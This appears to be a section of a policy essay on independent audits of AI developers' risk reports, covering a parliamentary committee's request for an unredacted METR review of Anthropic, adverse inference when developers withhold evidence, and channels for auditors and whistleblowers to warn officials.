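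The chair of a British parliamentary committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the committee to have restricted access to the unredacted November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December, refusing to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information, which White called highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

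In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) said that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, but sending the committee a copy of the report would give thieves another place to steal it from. A parliamentary office is unlikely to have the security that RAND recommends for the most valuable training secrets. The committee could instead send one or two members and a technical adviser to read the report in a controlled room at Anthropic's London office. They could then publish a short opinion on whether each redaction protects a real secret and whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

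A permanent oversight body would be better suited to this than a committee with many other duties. Byrne's committee has proposed a new regulator with legal power to require independent verification of safety claims, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants the regulator to be separate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which currently depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and would continue to provide technical evidence. If the regulator could read every unredacted audit, it could also notice when one developer withholds what others publish without harm.

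### When the developer refuses access

An auditor who has read the evidence can still reach a firm conclusion when that evidence is redacted from the published report, although readers cannot check the conclusion. If the developer refuses to show the auditor the evidence, the auditor may not be able to reach a conclusion, so a refusal calls for a different response than a redaction.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or, in serious cases, declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only after finding that the accounts are seriously wrong. The adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose goes further than declining, because the auditor would treat an unjustified refusal to share evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Without some such penalty, a developer with bad test results would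 do better to hide them than to share them.

The penalty for withholding information should depend on the developer's reason and on whether it offers a substitute. If Anthropic will not show METR a model's architecture but lets it test the model thoroughly, METR can say which questions remain open without assuming the worst. If a developer refuses to show the logs of a safety test it has publicized, and won't let even one auditor read them on its premises, the auditor should report the developer's claim about the test as unsupported and say that the refusal counts against it. The developer should first be able to explain its refusal to an independent mediator, because the auditor might have asked for more than it needed.

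### Concerns that cannot wait

Reviews before publication take time. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report took almost ten weeks, from 20 August 2025 to the final version dated 28 October. That is reasonable for a report about a model whose risks seem low, but far too slow if an auditor learns that a developer is about to run a dangerous model without working safeguards.

The auditor's contract should allow them to warn a named government body of a serious danger immediately, without the developer's approval. American trade-secrets law protects confidential disclosures to officials about suspected violations of the law, but a serious danger may not break any law, so the contract should cover that case explicitly. It should also provide a secure way to send the warning and limit the contents to what officials need to act, so that a report about failed monitoring doesn't include an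 unrelated training recipe.

Employees need a similar route, since they may know of a danger the developer has kept from its auditors. Former employees told Byrne's committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, and the committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in British safeguards. Auditors can help by asking developers directly about whistleblowing. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR published that answer but could not independently confirm it.
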